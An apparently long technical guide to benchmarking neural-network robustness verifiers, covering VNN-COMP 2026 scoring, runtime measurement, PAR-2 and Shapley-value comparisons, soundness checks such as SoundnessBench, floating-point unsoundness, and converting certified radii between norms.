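Two developers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, which placed second, by having the AI programming agent Claude Code write it over two months. It scored within 3 percent of α,β-CROWN, which a large team has developed over several years.

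A tool's speed affects its score only when the tool misses the time limit, because the organisers dropped the time bonus for fast tools in 2025. On one ACAS Xu instance, nnenum needed 0.02 seconds and NNV needed 18 seconds, and both earned 10 points.

Scaling each benchmark to 100 also gives individual instances very different weights. For a tool with no wrong answers, solving one more instance added 8.3 points to the final score on the smallest benchmark, which had 12 instances, and 0.09 points on the largest, which had 1,080.

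One tool's result can lower the other tools' scores. Because ACT reported 200 proofs on the vision transformer benchmark, α,β-CROWN scored only 61.5 points there and vibecheck 55.5. Without ACT, they would have scored 100 and 90.2. The overall order at the top would have stayed the same, with a gap of 69 points instead of 65.

More than half of that 65-point lead, 38.9 points, came from the traffic sign benchmark. α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples there and vibecheck found 22, and no tool proved anything. Proof counts are more relevant for comparing certified radii, and these differ by less than 2 percent.

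### Startup overhead

The last column of the table shows how long each tool took on a trivial problem. To measure this, the organisers ran every tool on tiny networks and took its shortest time over all instances.

The difference between 0.9 seconds of overhead for nnenum and 10.9 for ACT matters a great deal when the time limit is short. The benchmark of sentence classifiers allows 20 seconds per instance. If startup counted towards that limit, nnenum would have 19.1 seconds left to solve the problem and ACT only 9.1. With the 116-second limit of the ACAS Xu benchmark, they would have 115.1 and 105.1 seconds, a difference of less than 10 percent. VNN-COMP adjusts the time limits for each tool's overhead, so ACT's slow start did not reduce its solving time.

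A radius search multiplies startup overhead if the tool restarts for every probe. Over eleven probes, startup would take a total of about two minutes for ACT and ten seconds for nnenum.

Subtracting startup overhead can change which tool looks faster. The runtimes in the competition report evidently exclude it, since many are shorter than the tool's own startup time. On one easy ACAS Xu instance, the report lists 0.28 seconds for α,β-CROWN and 1.66 for vibecheck. With startup included, the times are about 5.9 and 3.4 seconds, so vibecheck is faster. Times without startup suit someone who verifies thousands of images in one session, but someone who checks a single image also has to wait for the tool to start.

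Subtracting the shortest time also leaves some overhead in the results on most benchmarks, because a larger network takes longer to load and compile than a tiny one. Bright and Agate use JAX, a numerical library that compiles a separate program for each new array size, and a run on a tiny network may not show how long this takes.

Other fixed delays come from the order in which a tool runs its steps. NeuralSAT took 11 to 12 seconds on most ACAS Xu instances it proved but found most counterexamples in under 0.6 seconds, so it may run an attack for a fixed time before starting a proof. SuperSimple's proofs took about 6.5 or about 9.6 seconds, with few in between, which fits its two stages, CROWN and then α-CROWN. On easy instances, a speed ranking mainly compares such fixed stages, some of which the tools' developers could shorten by changing a setting.

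### A procedure for timing the tools

The following steps prevent the most common errors.

1. Choose the clock. Wall-clock time is what the user waits for, while CPU time adds up the work of all cores. A tool that keeps 32 cores busy for 10 seconds uses 320 seconds of CPU time. Published tables use both, and confusing them can produce a 32-fold error.

2. Warm up. Run each tool once on a tuning image before timing it, so that it has loaded its libraries and compiled its code. Record this first run separately, because a user pays for it at least once.

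3. Wait for the GPU. A program usually hands work to the GPU and continues before the GPU has finished. If the clock stops at that moment, it may show 2 milliseconds for a calculation that takes 500. The program has to synchronise with the GPU before each reading of the clock. Timing the whole process from outside avoids the problem but includes the startup.

4. Limit threads and memory. Numerical libraries often start one thread per core by default. Eight jobs on a 32-core machine may then start 256 threads, which slow one another down. Every job needs a fixed set of cores and a fixed amount of memory.

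5. Fix the batch size and report it. If a tool processes 100 images together in 50 seconds, the average is half a second per image, but the first answer arrives only after 50 seconds. The largest possible batch depends on the GPU's memory, so a tool may be faster on a 24 GB card than on a 16 GB card for this reason alone. VNN-COMP runs one instance at a time, though its organisers list a batch mode among their ideas for the future.

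6. Check the solver licences. Some licences for solvers such as Gurobi allow only a few jobs at once or contact a server at every start. A job that waits for a licence looks slow, and one that fails to get it looks like a failure of the verifier.

7. Repeat the runs. Five runs per instance, in random order and with different seeds, are enough to show how much the times vary. The median is a good summary because a single interrupted run does not affect it. If five runs are too expensive, repeating a random tenth of the instances will still give an idea of the variation.

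BenchExec, a free program popular for testing software verifiers, handles much of step 4. It uses Linux control groups to limit the cores, memory and time that a tool and every process it starts can use. It does not divide a GPU, so GPU jobs should run one at a time. The VNN-COMP organisers have published their evaluation platform, which runs the competition's procedure on a local server.

A comparison should test separately whether its memory limit changes the results. König gave each CPU run 3 GB of memory, and nnenum ran out on 746 of 2,500 MNIST instances. With 30 GB, nnenum solved few additional instances and mostly timed out instead.

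Step 7 matters most on a machine with other users. The runtime table in *CNN-Cert* may contain an example. On an eight-layer MNIST network with 5 filters per layer, the older tool Fast-Lin took 46 and 47 seconds under two norms and 112 seconds under the third. A trivial Lipschitz calculation also took several times as long under that third norm. The calculations are nearly the same for every norm, and on most other networks the times were almost equal across norms. Another job running on the machine would explain both delays, but confirming this would require repeated runs. The table still reports a speed-up for CNN-Cert of 8.8 under the third norm and 3.4 under the other two.

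### The baseline's code can decide the speed-up

CNN-Cert's abstract reports a speed-up of up to 17 times over Fast-Lin. Fast-Lin accepts only fully connected layers, so the experimenters had to convert each convolution into a dense matrix, which is mostly zeros.

The CNN-Cert team also wrote a version of Fast-Lin with sparse matrices, which store only the nonzero entries. Fast-Lin's mathematical method stays the same, so comparing CNN-Cert with this version gives a much better idea of what CNN-Cert's method contributes. The ranges below cover the three norms.

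| Network | Hidden neurons | CNN-Cert (s) | Speed-up over dense Fast-Lin | Speed-up over sparse Fast-Lin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers, 5 filters | 3,380 | 0.05–0.06 | 12–14 | 21–25 |
| MNIST, 3 layers, 5 filters | 6,260 | 0.25–0.26 | 16–17 | 9–10 |
| MNIST, 6 layers, 5 filters | 12,300 | 4.6–4.7 | 5.5–5.6 | 2.1–2.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 8 layers, 5 filters | 20,720 | 24–29 | 3.8–5.1 | 1.0–1.3 |
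| MNIST, 8 layers, 10 filters | 29,120 | 61–62 | not run | 0.9–1.0 |
| MNIST, 8 layers, 20 filters | 58,240 | 422–423 | not run | 0.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers, 20 filters | 76,400 | 431–432 | not run | 0.7 |

A speed-up below 1 means that CNN-Cert was slower. On the largest networks, sparse Fast-Lin was faster than CNN-Cert, even though the paper's text states the opposite. On the smallest network, sparse Fast-Lin was slower than the dense version, probably because handling sparse matrices adds overhead and saves time overall only when the matrices are large.

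The figure of 17 is correct, but it holds for one small network and a baseline badly suited to convolutions. This 2018 result is weak evidence about current tools, but the same error is easy to make today, for instance by comparing a new GPU program with an older method that runs on one CPU core. If the new tool's main advantage is better code, evaluators should state this. Otherwise, they should also implement the baseline efficiently and report the speed-up for every network size, not just the maximum.

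### Time-outs are incomplete measurements

When a tool reaches a limit of 100 seconds without an answer, we know only that it needs more than 100 seconds. Statisticians call such a measurement censored. Leaving these instances out of the average makes a tool that times out on hard problems look faster than it is.

A common remedy is PAR-2, a penalised average runtime that counts each time-out as twice the time limit. With a limit of 100 seconds, a tool that solves nine of ten instances in 1 second each and times out on the tenth has a PAR-2 score of 20.9 seconds, while a tool that solves all ten in 15 seconds each has a score of 15 seconds.

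- Over solved instances only, A averages 1 second and B averages 15.
- If a time-out counts as 100 seconds, A averages (9 + 100)/10 = 10.9 seconds and B still averages 15.
- Under PAR-2, A averages (9 + 200)/10 = 20.9 seconds and B 15.

B wins only under PAR-2. With a 60-second limit, A's PAR-2 average would be 12.9 seconds and A would win again. The factor of two is a convention, so a comparison that relies on PAR-2 should also report the number of time-outs and whether the ranking changes under a different time limit.

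König's experiments show how large the effect can be. He ran five CPU verifiers on MNIST networks with ReLU activations, and 1,913 instances were solved by at least one of them. His published averages count each unsolved instance as 3,600 seconds. The last two columns are calculated from his figures.

| Verifier | Solved | Published average (s) | Average over solved instances (s) | PAR-2 (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
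| VeriNet | 1,799 | 263 | 52 | 478 |
| nnenum | 1,754 | 389 | 98 | 688 |
| Marabou | 1,001 | 1,801 | 162 | 3,517 |
| Neurify | 871 | 1,964 | 7 | 3,925 |
| BaB | 358 | 3,241 | 1,682 | 6,167 |

Neurify solved fewer than half as many instances as VeriNet and ranks fourth under PAR-2, but it appears seven times as fast as VeriNet if we average only the instances each tool solved.

But Neurify rejected many networks because it could not read their image format, and time-outs were a minority of its failures. More time would not have helped it read those networks, so calling these instances censored is also wrong. A table should list time-outs, memory failures and unsupported networks separately, and compare runtimes only on networks that every tool can load.

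A cactus plot shows more than an average does. It sorts each tool's solved instances by runtime and plots the number solved against the time needed for each. The curve ends at the last solved instance, so there is no need to invent a runtime for time-outs. Two curves can cross, because a tool that is fast on easy instances may be slow on hard ones. On the easy ACAS Xu instance mentioned above, nnenum took 0.02 seconds and α,β-CROWN took 0.28, but on a harder one nnenum took 67 seconds and α,β-CROWN took 12.9.

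If the instances have different time limits, a curve in a cactus plot may flatten because the short limits have expired, not because the remaining problems are hard. A separate plot for each limit avoids this. A cactus plot also sorts each tool's times independently, so the hundredth instance on one curve may not be the hundredth on another. A scatter plot, with one point per instance and one tool on each axis, shows which tool was faster on each instance.

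### Plotting radius against time

A runtime comparison between tools that certify different radii is incomplete. CNN-Cert's results show both a clear case and an unclear one under l_inf:

| Network | Tool | Average certified radius | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 layers, 5 filters | CNN-Cert | 0.0426 | 0.25 |
| | Fast-Lin, sparse | 0.0381 | about 2.4 |
| MNIST, 8 layers, 20 filters | CNN-Cert | 0.0147 | 422 |
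| | Fast-Lin, sparse | 0.0112 | about 250 |

The sparse times are approximate because they are derived from the published ratios. On the small network, CNN-Cert certifies a larger radius and runs faster. On the large network, it certifies a radius 31 percent larger but takes about 1.7 times as long, so the better tool depends on whether the user needs a larger radius or a shorter runtime.

For a tool that searches for the radius, the experimenter can plot average certified radius against time from a single run. The search log contains the time of every successful probe and the radius it proved. The experimenter finds the largest radius proved for each image after 1, 10, 60 and 300 seconds, then averages over the images at each time to get four points on the curve. An image with no proof yet counts as zero, so time-outs need no special treatment. If a tool starts slowly, its curve stays at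 zero for the first few seconds.

The starting radius affects the early part of such a curve. A search that starts at a tiny radius gets its first proof quickly, while one that starts near the attack distance may not prove anything in its first minute.

### When the tools solve different instances

A ranking by total score is a poor reason to use only the winner if a lower-ranked tool solves instances that the winner cannot.

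König ran eight complete verifiers from 2022 or earlier with their default settings on 79 MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, using 100 images per network. The runs took about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time. His main analysis used an l_inf radius of 0.012.

One of his measures is the marginal contribution, the number of instances that only a given tool solves. It undervalues tools that solve the same instances. If A and B solve the same four instances and only C solves a fifth, the marginal contributions are 0, 0 and 1. A and B look worthless, although removing both would leave four instances unsolved.

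The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, avoids this. A tool's Shapley value is the average number of solved instances it adds when the tools join a team one at a time, taken over all possible orders. In the example, A adds four instances if it joins before B and none if it joins after, so its value is 2. B's value is also 2, and C's is 1. The values add up to the number of instances that the tools solve together.

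The results for the five CPU tools on MNIST networks with ReLU activations were:

| Verifier | Solved | Marginal contribution | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | 1,799 | 16 | 618 |
| nnenum | 1,754 | 18 | 600 |
| Marabou | 1,001 | 20 | 312 |
| Neurify | 871 | 26 | 265 |
| BaB | 358 | 23 | 118 |

The order by marginal contribution is nearly the reverse of the order by instances solved. VeriNet and nnenum solve many of the same instances, so each adds little to the other. α,β-CROWN solved the most MNIST instances of the three GPU tools (2,247), but its marginal contribution was zero because at least one of the other two also solved each of those instances.

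The contributions also depend on the radius. Over nine radii from 0.004 to 0.04, Marabou alone solved 784 MNIST instances, more than any other CPU tool, and its advantage grew with the radius.

Two verifiers together can solve more instances than one in the same total computing time. König calculated that VeriNet and nnenum with 1,800 seconds each would solve 1,817 MNIST instances, compared with 1,799 for VeriNet alone with 3,600 seconds, a gain of 1 percent. On CIFAR-10, Neurify and VeriNet together would solve 963, compared with 915 for Neurify alone, a gain of 5 percent. Because these gains are small, running two tools was worthwhile mainly for users who needed as many proofs as possible.

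Some of this complementarity came from software problems. Most failures of the CPU tools on CIFAR-10 networks were errors, often because a tool did not support the network's structure. König also ran VeriNet through an interface that contained an outdated version of it. Better file support could make the tools perform more alike without changing their algorithms.

Other tools probably add less now than they did then, because in 2026 α,β-CROWN had the highest score, alone or tied, on 21 of the 24 regular benchmarks. Totals can't confirm this, since they don't show which instances each tool solved. Vibecheck and α,β-CROWN each proved 139 of the 200 Tiny ImageNet instances, but those could be the same 139 or differ in dozens of cases. The competition publishes every tool's answer for every instance, so anyone can compute the overlap and the Shapley values from the result files.

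## Checking that the certificates are true

A false certificate appears in the results as a larger certified radius, and an unsound tool often produces one faster than a sound tool produces a true certificate. If nobody checks the certificates, the tool with the worst bug can rank first on both radius and runtime.

The margin 1 − ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x2), used earlier to compare norms, shows how this happens. Its minimal adversarial distance under l_inf is 0.5. Bound propagation replaces each ReLU with the upper line x/2 + ε/2. If a programmer forgets the constant ε/2, the tool computes a lower bound of 1 − ε on the margin and certifies every radius below 1, up to twice the true distance. But the margin is −0.2 at (0.6, 0.6), which lies inside the ball of radius 1.

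The faulty tool is fast because its bound is positive straight away. A sound tool would go on to optimise slopes or split neurons, often until time ran out.

A few false certificates can decide a comparison. Suppose a tool correctly certifies a radius of 0.020 on 95 of 100 images, but on the other five a bug makes the search return its upper limit of 0.2. The average radius rises from 0.020 to 0.029, or 45 percent.

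### Attack every certified ball

The easiest check is to search for an adversarial example inside the ball that the tool certified around each image, using the same norm and pixel limits. A single adversarial example refutes the certificate. The attack should run on the original network file, because a conversion error in the tool's copy would otherwise affect both the certificate and the attack. The experimenter should also recompute the size of the perturbation in high precision, since an example just outside the ball does not refute the certificate.

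An attack easily exposes large errors such as the missing constant. But if a certified radius is only 2 percent too large, all the adversarial examples in the ball lie in a thin shell at its edge, and the attack may miss them. Stronger attacks are therefore worth running on old results too. For example, the 2026 attack ceiling of 50.5 percent, described earlier, conflicts with a verified accuracy of 53 percent published in 2025.

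Every adversarial example that an attack or tool finds for an image is worth keeping. Its distance from the image can be measured in all three norms, so it can refute certificates in norms other than the one it was found in.

### Compare the tools' verdicts

If one tool certifies a radius of 0.03 and another returns an adversarial example at 0.025, running the network on that example shows which tool is wrong. VNN-COMP settles disagreements this way, and the tool that reports a violation has to prove it. Two different certified radii do not contradict each other, since both are lower bounds.

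This check misses a false proof when no tool finds a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes how this happened at VNN-COMP 2023, where the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every instance of the vision transformer benchmark. No participant could produce a counterexample, but the result later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver. ACT's 200 proofs on the same benchmark in 2026 also went unrefuted, but given the 2023 case, that is weak evidence that they are sound.

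Tools may also agree on a false certificate because they share code. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both computed bounds with the auto_LiRPA library. An average-pooling layer slides a window across the image, and the library computed bounds as if each step were as long as the window was wide. On networks with a different step length, it returned wrong bounds without warning, and both tools reported the same false proofs. SuperSimple also builds on this library, so agreement among the three tools may not be independent evidence that a certificate is true.

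### Run instances with known answers

Zhou and colleagues built their benchmark, SoundnessBench, to test verifiers without relying on other tools. They planted counterexamples that attacks would be unlikely to find:

1. They generated random inputs of 10 to 75 numbers, each with one of two labels. For half of the inputs, they chose a point near the edge of the surrounding l_inf ball and gave it the wrong label.
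2. They trained a network to misclassify these planted points by a small margin, while adversarial training made it classify other points in the balls correctly. A larger margin would have made the planted points easier to find.
3. They attacked the trained network with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and with a collection of attacks called AutoAttack. They kept only the planted counterexamples that all of these attacks missed.

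In total, 206 hidden counterexamples remained in 26 networks. The misclassified regions are tiny. In one network with a ball radius of 0.5, the planted counterexamples were on average about 0.00026 from the nearest correctly classified point.

Any proof on these instances is false. The table gives the number of false proofs, calculated from the published percentages.

| Tool | Average pooling (20 instances) | Tanh (18) | Vision transformer (20) | All others (148) |
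|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 0 | 10 | 19 | 0 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | 0 | not supported | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 0 | not supported | 0 |

The errors are concentrated in particular layer types, so testing only ordinary ReLU networks would have revealed none of them. The auto_LiRPA developers used these test cases to fix their bug. Marabou's developers suspected that the problem was in its connection to the Gurobi solver, but did not find the exact cause.

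A tool that always answers "unknown" would pass this test. SoundnessBench also contains instances without planted counterexamples, which Zhou and colleagues added so that developers could not assume every instance has one. The number of these that a tool proves gives some idea of how much of its proof code the test exercised. All the balls are l_inf balls, so the benchmark cannot expose errors in a tool's l_2 or l_1 code. The same training recipe should work for those norms if both the planted points and the training attack use them.

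VNN-COMP 2026 used a version with 60 instances on two networks. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples and vibecheck found 39, so the planted points were no longer hard for the strongest tools to find. CORA and SuperSimple found none.

The SAT ReLU benchmark, also part of VNN-COMP, has known answers because it is built from 3SAT formulas. Edoardo Manino generated 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas and encoded each as a ReLU network with one hidden layer, in much the same way as the hardness proof in the first section. A counterexample exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so the benchmark tests for both false counterexamples and false proofs.

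In 2026, α,β-CROWN, vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright answered all 100 instances correctly. But the 50 satisfiable instances are a weak test of proof code. SobolBox, which produces no sound proofs, found counterexamples for 49 of them, so most tools' initial attacks probably settle these instances before any proof begins. Switching off the attack would make the test much more demanding. The benchmark also contains only fully connected ReLU networks, so it cannot expose errors like those in the table above, which occurred on networks with average pooling, tanh or transformer layers.

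### Ask for proofs that another program can check

Some verifiers write out a proof that a much simpler program can check. The earlier branch-and-bound example shows what such a proof contains. It concerned the margin ReLU(x1 + x2 + 3) − ReLU(x1 − x2) in the l_inf ball of radius 1.2 around (0, 0), where the first neuron is always active. A written proof uses the same split on the second neuron and shows in each case that the margin cannot reach zero:

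- If x1 − x2 is at most 0, a counterexample would need x1 + x2 + 3 ≤ 0. Adding the limits x1 ≥ −1.2 and x2 ≥ −1.2 gives 0.6 ≤ 0, which is impossible.
- If x1 − x2 is at least 0, a counterexample would need 3 + 2·x2 ≤ 0. Adding twice the limit x2 ≥ −1.2 again gives 0.6 ≤ 0.

The verifier has to find the split and the multipliers (1 and 1 in the first case, 2 in the second). The checker only has to confirm that the two cases cover every possibility and that the sums are right, and it can use exact fractions to do so. If an error in the search, the solver or the GPU code makes the proof invalid, the checker rejects it.

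The checker can detect that the verifier read the wrong network, norm or radius only if it reads the original files itself. Proofs can also become very long, because branch and bound may produce thousands of cases. Zhou and colleagues point out that each proof-producing method is specific to one verifier, so it doesn't work with most other tools. Ladner and colleagues list mandatory proofs only as a long-term goal for VNN-COMP.

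### Rounding in the verifier and in the network

Even a tool without programming errors can issue a false certificate, because computers round numbers. The problem arises in three steps:

1. The mathematical proof concerns a network that computes with real numbers and never rounds.
2. The verifier usually computes its bounds in 32-bit floating point, which keeps about seven significant digits. A true lower bound of −0.000001 on the margin may come out as +0.000001. Careful tools avoid this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up.
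3. The deployed network rounds too, and its output depends on the order of its operations. In 64-bit arithmetic, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0 when computed from left to right, but 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1.

A radius search makes the error in step 2 more likely, because it ends near the largest radius with a positive bound, where that bound is almost zero. The resulting error in the radius is usually far too small to change a ranking. Requiring every tool's bound to exceed a small allowance, such as 0.00001, removes most of the risk.

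Rounding the bounds carefully does not solve the problem in step 3. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that a verifier can be sound for the real-number network and unsound for the deployed one. If the verifier adds the three numbers above in the second order, no rounding occurs and both its bounds are exactly 1, but a network that adds them in the first order outputs 0. The bounds are guaranteed to cover the deployed result only if the verifier uses the orders that give the smallest and largest values. Ten numbers can be added in more than 34 million ways, and a GPU may change the order from one run to the next.

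An attacker can exploit this deliberately. Consider a few neurons that compute

s = 1 − ((2^24 + 1) − 2^24)

Suppose a network computes s = 1 − ((2^24 + 1) − 2^24). In real arithmetic s is 0, but in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic 2^24 + 1 rounds to 2^24, so s is 1. If the network adds 1,000·s to the score of a wrong class, a proof about the real-number network does not establish how the 32-bit version behaves. Szász and colleagues built networks whose outputs depend on the precision or order of operations, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on them.

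They distinguish this from two demonstrations published in 2021. Zombori and colleagues exploited numerical errors in a mixed-integer solver, which is a failure at step 2. Jia and Rinard's attack works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different precisions.

### How often rounding produces a false certificate

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured the problem on a certifier that should have been unlikely to issue false certificates. The certifier divides the margin by a global Lipschitz constant, which usually gives a radius far below the true distance to the decision boundary. It also computes in exact fractions, and its developers had formally verified its code, so the only remaining source of error was rounding in the network itself.

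False certificates existed for all three networks tested, but only at l_2 radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual radii of 0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for Fashion-MNIST and 0.141 for CIFAR-10, an attack on every certified test image found no false certificates.

Murray then tampered with the network by adding a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelling it in the output layer. This leaves the network almost unchanged in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic the large values increase rounding errors about a millionfold. The MNIST network's accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 images. The attack refuted 24 of those certificates. On similarly altered networks, it refuted 204 certificates for Fashion-MNIST and 370 for CIFAR-10, or 7.9 percent of those issued for CIFAR-10. More certificates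 may be false, since the attack can miss counterexamples.

For a comparison on ordinary research networks, software bugs are therefore a much greater danger than rounding in the network. Rounding becomes a more serious concern if the weights come from someone who might want to make the verifier issue false certificates.

### What floating-point soundness costs

Murray's own certifier keeps the Lipschitz constant L of the real-number network and adds an allowance D for the most that rounding can change the outcome anywhere in the ball. The test becomes

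margin > L·ε + D

With a margin of 1 and L = 2, the certified radius without the allowance is 0.5. If D is 0.01, the radius falls to 0.495. On a tampered network, D became so large that the test failed, and the certifier rejected every certificate the attack had refuted.

Verified accuracy fell only slightly on all the models except those for CIFAR-10. Measuring the rounding errors against a 64-bit run before deployment recovered most of that loss. Each image takes milliseconds on a CPU.

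Accounting for rounding can hurt other methods much more. GPUPoly, a bound-propagation verifier in the ERAN framework, also accounts for it. In 32-bit arithmetic, its standard version certified almost nothing on four of five image models because its rounding allowances exceeded the margins. Murray's certifier was also more than ten times as fast as GPUPoly. However, the image models had been trained for global l_2 robustness, which favours Lipschitz methods, and Murray's certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks. A proof assistant has checked the certifier's theory, but not the Python program that implements it.

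A comparison should state which arithmetic each certificate covers. PyRAT's developers, for example, promise floating-point soundness only on the CPU. Their 2026 competition entry ran on a machine with a GPU, so the promise may not cover all of the entry's results.

### When a counterexample counts

Rounding also makes counterexamples hard to judge. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that violated the input or output conditions by up to a small tolerance, so two opposite answers could both count as correct. Suppose x may range from 0 to 1 and the margin is 1.00005 − x. The margin never falls below 0.00005, so a proof of robustness is correct. But with an input tolerance of 0.0001, another tool could submit x = 1.0001, where the margin is −0.00005, and the organisers would have had to accept it too.

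The 2026 rules, as Ladner and colleagues describe them, allow no tolerance on the input. The organisers run the submitted input through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime on a CPU and sort the result into three classes:

- If the output meets the conditions exactly, the counterexample is correct and overrules any tool that reported a proof.
- If the output misses the conditions by at most 0.0001, the tool earns full points, but the counterexample does not overrule anyone's proof.
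- Otherwise, the answer is incorrect.

Opposite answers can therefore still both earn points in a borderline case, but the organisers no longer treat the counterexample as established. The reference run also rounds numbers, so a different machine might classify the same input differently.

The same rule applies when comparing radii. For l_inf, checking each pixel against its limits is enough. For l_2 and l_1, the experimenter should add up the squared changes or the absolute changes, respectively, in exact fractions, because rounding in a sum of hundreds of terms can make a point just outside the ball appear to be inside it, or the reverse.

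### Errors and penalties in VNN-COMP 2026

A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, so one error cancelled fifteen successes. Five tools had no recorded errors: vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, n2v and Bright. The others were:

| Tool | Correct answers | Incorrect answers | Share incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 | 0.03% |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 | 0.06% |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 | 0.4% |
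| ACT | 1,558 | 10 | 0.6% |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 | 0.9% |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 | 3.4% |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 | 4.0% |
| Agate | 254 | 955 | 79% |

The organisers label these counts "Incorrect Results (or Missing CE)", so they include both false proofs and cases where a tool reported a violation without a valid counterexample. Agate's developer says a last-minute bug produced invalid counterexamples, which probably explains most of Agate's 955 errors. The table leaves out any false proof that no other tool refuted.

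A verifier can earn full marks even if its method is unsound. SobolBox did so on two benchmarks, where it claimed 79 proofs in total, because its answers matched those of the sound tools. Its developer admits that its claimed proofs are unsound.

The penalties for wrong answers changed the results. On SoundnessBench, α,β-CROWN solved 59 instances and vibecheck solved 53, but a single error left α,β-CROWN with 440 points to vibecheck's 530. NeuralSAT's 86 errors on the sentence classifiers reduced its score there to zero. If wrong answers had earned zero points instead of losing points, NeuralSAT would have finished with about 1,860 points and overtaken PyRAT for third place.

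A penalty of this size discourages guessing only if the organisers detect errors. If they caught every error, guessing would raise a tool's score only if the tool was right more than 93.75 percent of the time. If they caught one error in five, being right 69 percent of the time would be enough. An error also matters more on a small benchmark. One error takes 1.4 points off a tool's score on the 1,080 sentence classifier instances, but on the smallest benchmark in the regular track, with 12 instances, one error cancelled nnenum's three correct answers. Scores can't fall below zero, so further errors there would not have lowered nnenum's score.

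### Whether to exclude, penalise or flag a tool

Excluding every tool with an error is simple, but it would have removed the 2026 winner for one wrong answer in 3,165. It also favours tools that attempt little, because they have fewer chances to make an error. A 150-point penalty works in a points system but has no natural equivalent for a certified radius. Merely flagging the tool leaves its false radii in the average.

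For a comparison of radii, it makes more sense to handle each error according to its cause. An invalid counterexample doesn't enlarge any certified radius, so the experimenter can treat it as a failed attempt and report it separately. A false proof is more serious, because it casts doubt on every other certificate that the same code produced. The auto_LiRPA bug cast doubt on all results for networks with average pooling, while results for other networks could stand. The developers should have a chance to fix the error. The experimenter then reruns the whole test and publishes both sets of results.

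If nobody can find the cause, as with Marabou's errors, the tool should stay out of the ranking, with its radii and number of refuted certificates listed separately. Deleting only the images with refuted certificates would be the worst choice, because it would improve the tool's record while keeping any false certificates that the checks missed.

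## Reading differences across norms and architectures

A table of certified radii is easy to misread even when every certificate is correct. A small radius may mean that the network is fragile, that the verifier's bounds are loose, or that distances in that norm are numerically small.

### What a radius in one norm implies in another

Let δ be a change to an input with d coordinates. Its sizes in the three norms satisfy

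‖δ‖_inf ≤ ‖δ‖_2 ≤ ‖δ‖_1

‖δ‖_2 ≤ √d · ‖δ‖_inf and ‖δ‖_1 ≤ √d · ‖δ‖_2

The first line holds because the sum of squares includes the largest square, and because squaring a sum of absolute values gives the sum of squares plus nonnegative terms. All three sizes are equal when only one coordinate changes. In the second line, the first inequality holds because none of the d squares exceeds the largest, and the second is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Both become equalities when every coordinate changes by the same amount.

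For every network and input, the true minimal adversarial distance under l_inf is at most the one under l_2, which is at most the one under l_1. The perturbation that gives the nearest adversarial example under l_1 has an l_2 norm no larger than its l_1 norm, so the minimal l_2 distance cannot exceed the minimal l_1 distance. The same argument applies to l_2 and l_inf.

Certificates also convert between norms. An l_2 certificate of radius r guarantees the same radius in l_1, because the l_2 norm of a perturbation is never larger than its l_1 norm. In l_inf it guarantees only r/√d, where d is the number of input coordinates, because changing every coordinate by r/√d gives a perturbation of l_2 norm r.

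| Certificate of radius r under | Implied l_inf radius | Implied l_2 radius | Implied l_1 radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_inf | r | r | r |
| l_2 | r/√d | r | r |
| l_1 | r/d | r/√d | r |

These conversions are weak for images. An MNIST image has 784 coordinates, so √d is 28, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, so √d is about 55.4. An l_2 certificate of 24/255 on CIFAR-10, a radius from the SDP-CROWN tests, implies an l_inf radius of 0.43/255. Pixel values in an 8-bit image change in steps of 1/255, so the converted certificate covers no other 8-bit image.

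The conversions are more useful for finding mistakes. If a tool's l_1 radius for an image is smaller than its own l_2 radius, the tool can report the l_2 radius under both norms. The global Lipschitz baseline in *CNN-Cert* needed this correction. On a 6-layer MNIST network, it certified a radius of 0.0102 under l_2 but only 0.0006 under l_1. Using the l_2 radius for both would have made the l_1 radius 17 times as large without further computation.

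Attack distances in one norm also give bounds in another, since an adversarial example at l_inf distance a is at an l_2 distance of at most √d · a. On a LeNet network for MNIST, where √d = 28, *CNN-Cert* lists an average attack distance of 0.1705 under l_inf and 5.13 under l_2. The examples from the l_inf attack therefore have an average l_2 distance of at most 28 · 0.1705 ≈ 4.77. If both attacks used the same images and targets, these examples were closer in l_2, on average, than those from the attack designed for l_2.

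### Combining an l_1 and an l_inf certificate

Two certificates for the same image can imply more than either does alone. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, consider an l_1 certificate of radius ε1 and an l_inf certificate of radius ε∞. They assume neither ball contains the other, so ε1 lies between ε∞ and d · ε∞.

For any classifier, the two certificates together imply an l_2 certificate of radius

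√(ε∞² + (ε1 − ε∞)²/(d − 1))

This is the l_2 distance at which a change can first leave both balls. The smallest such change in l_2 shifts one coordinate by ε∞ and spreads the remaining ε1 − ε∞ evenly over the others.

A linear classifier allows a larger radius. Its decision boundary is flat, so if both balls lie on one side of it, their convex hull does too. The largest l_2 ball inside that hull has radius

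ε1 / √(ε1/ε∞ − α + α²)

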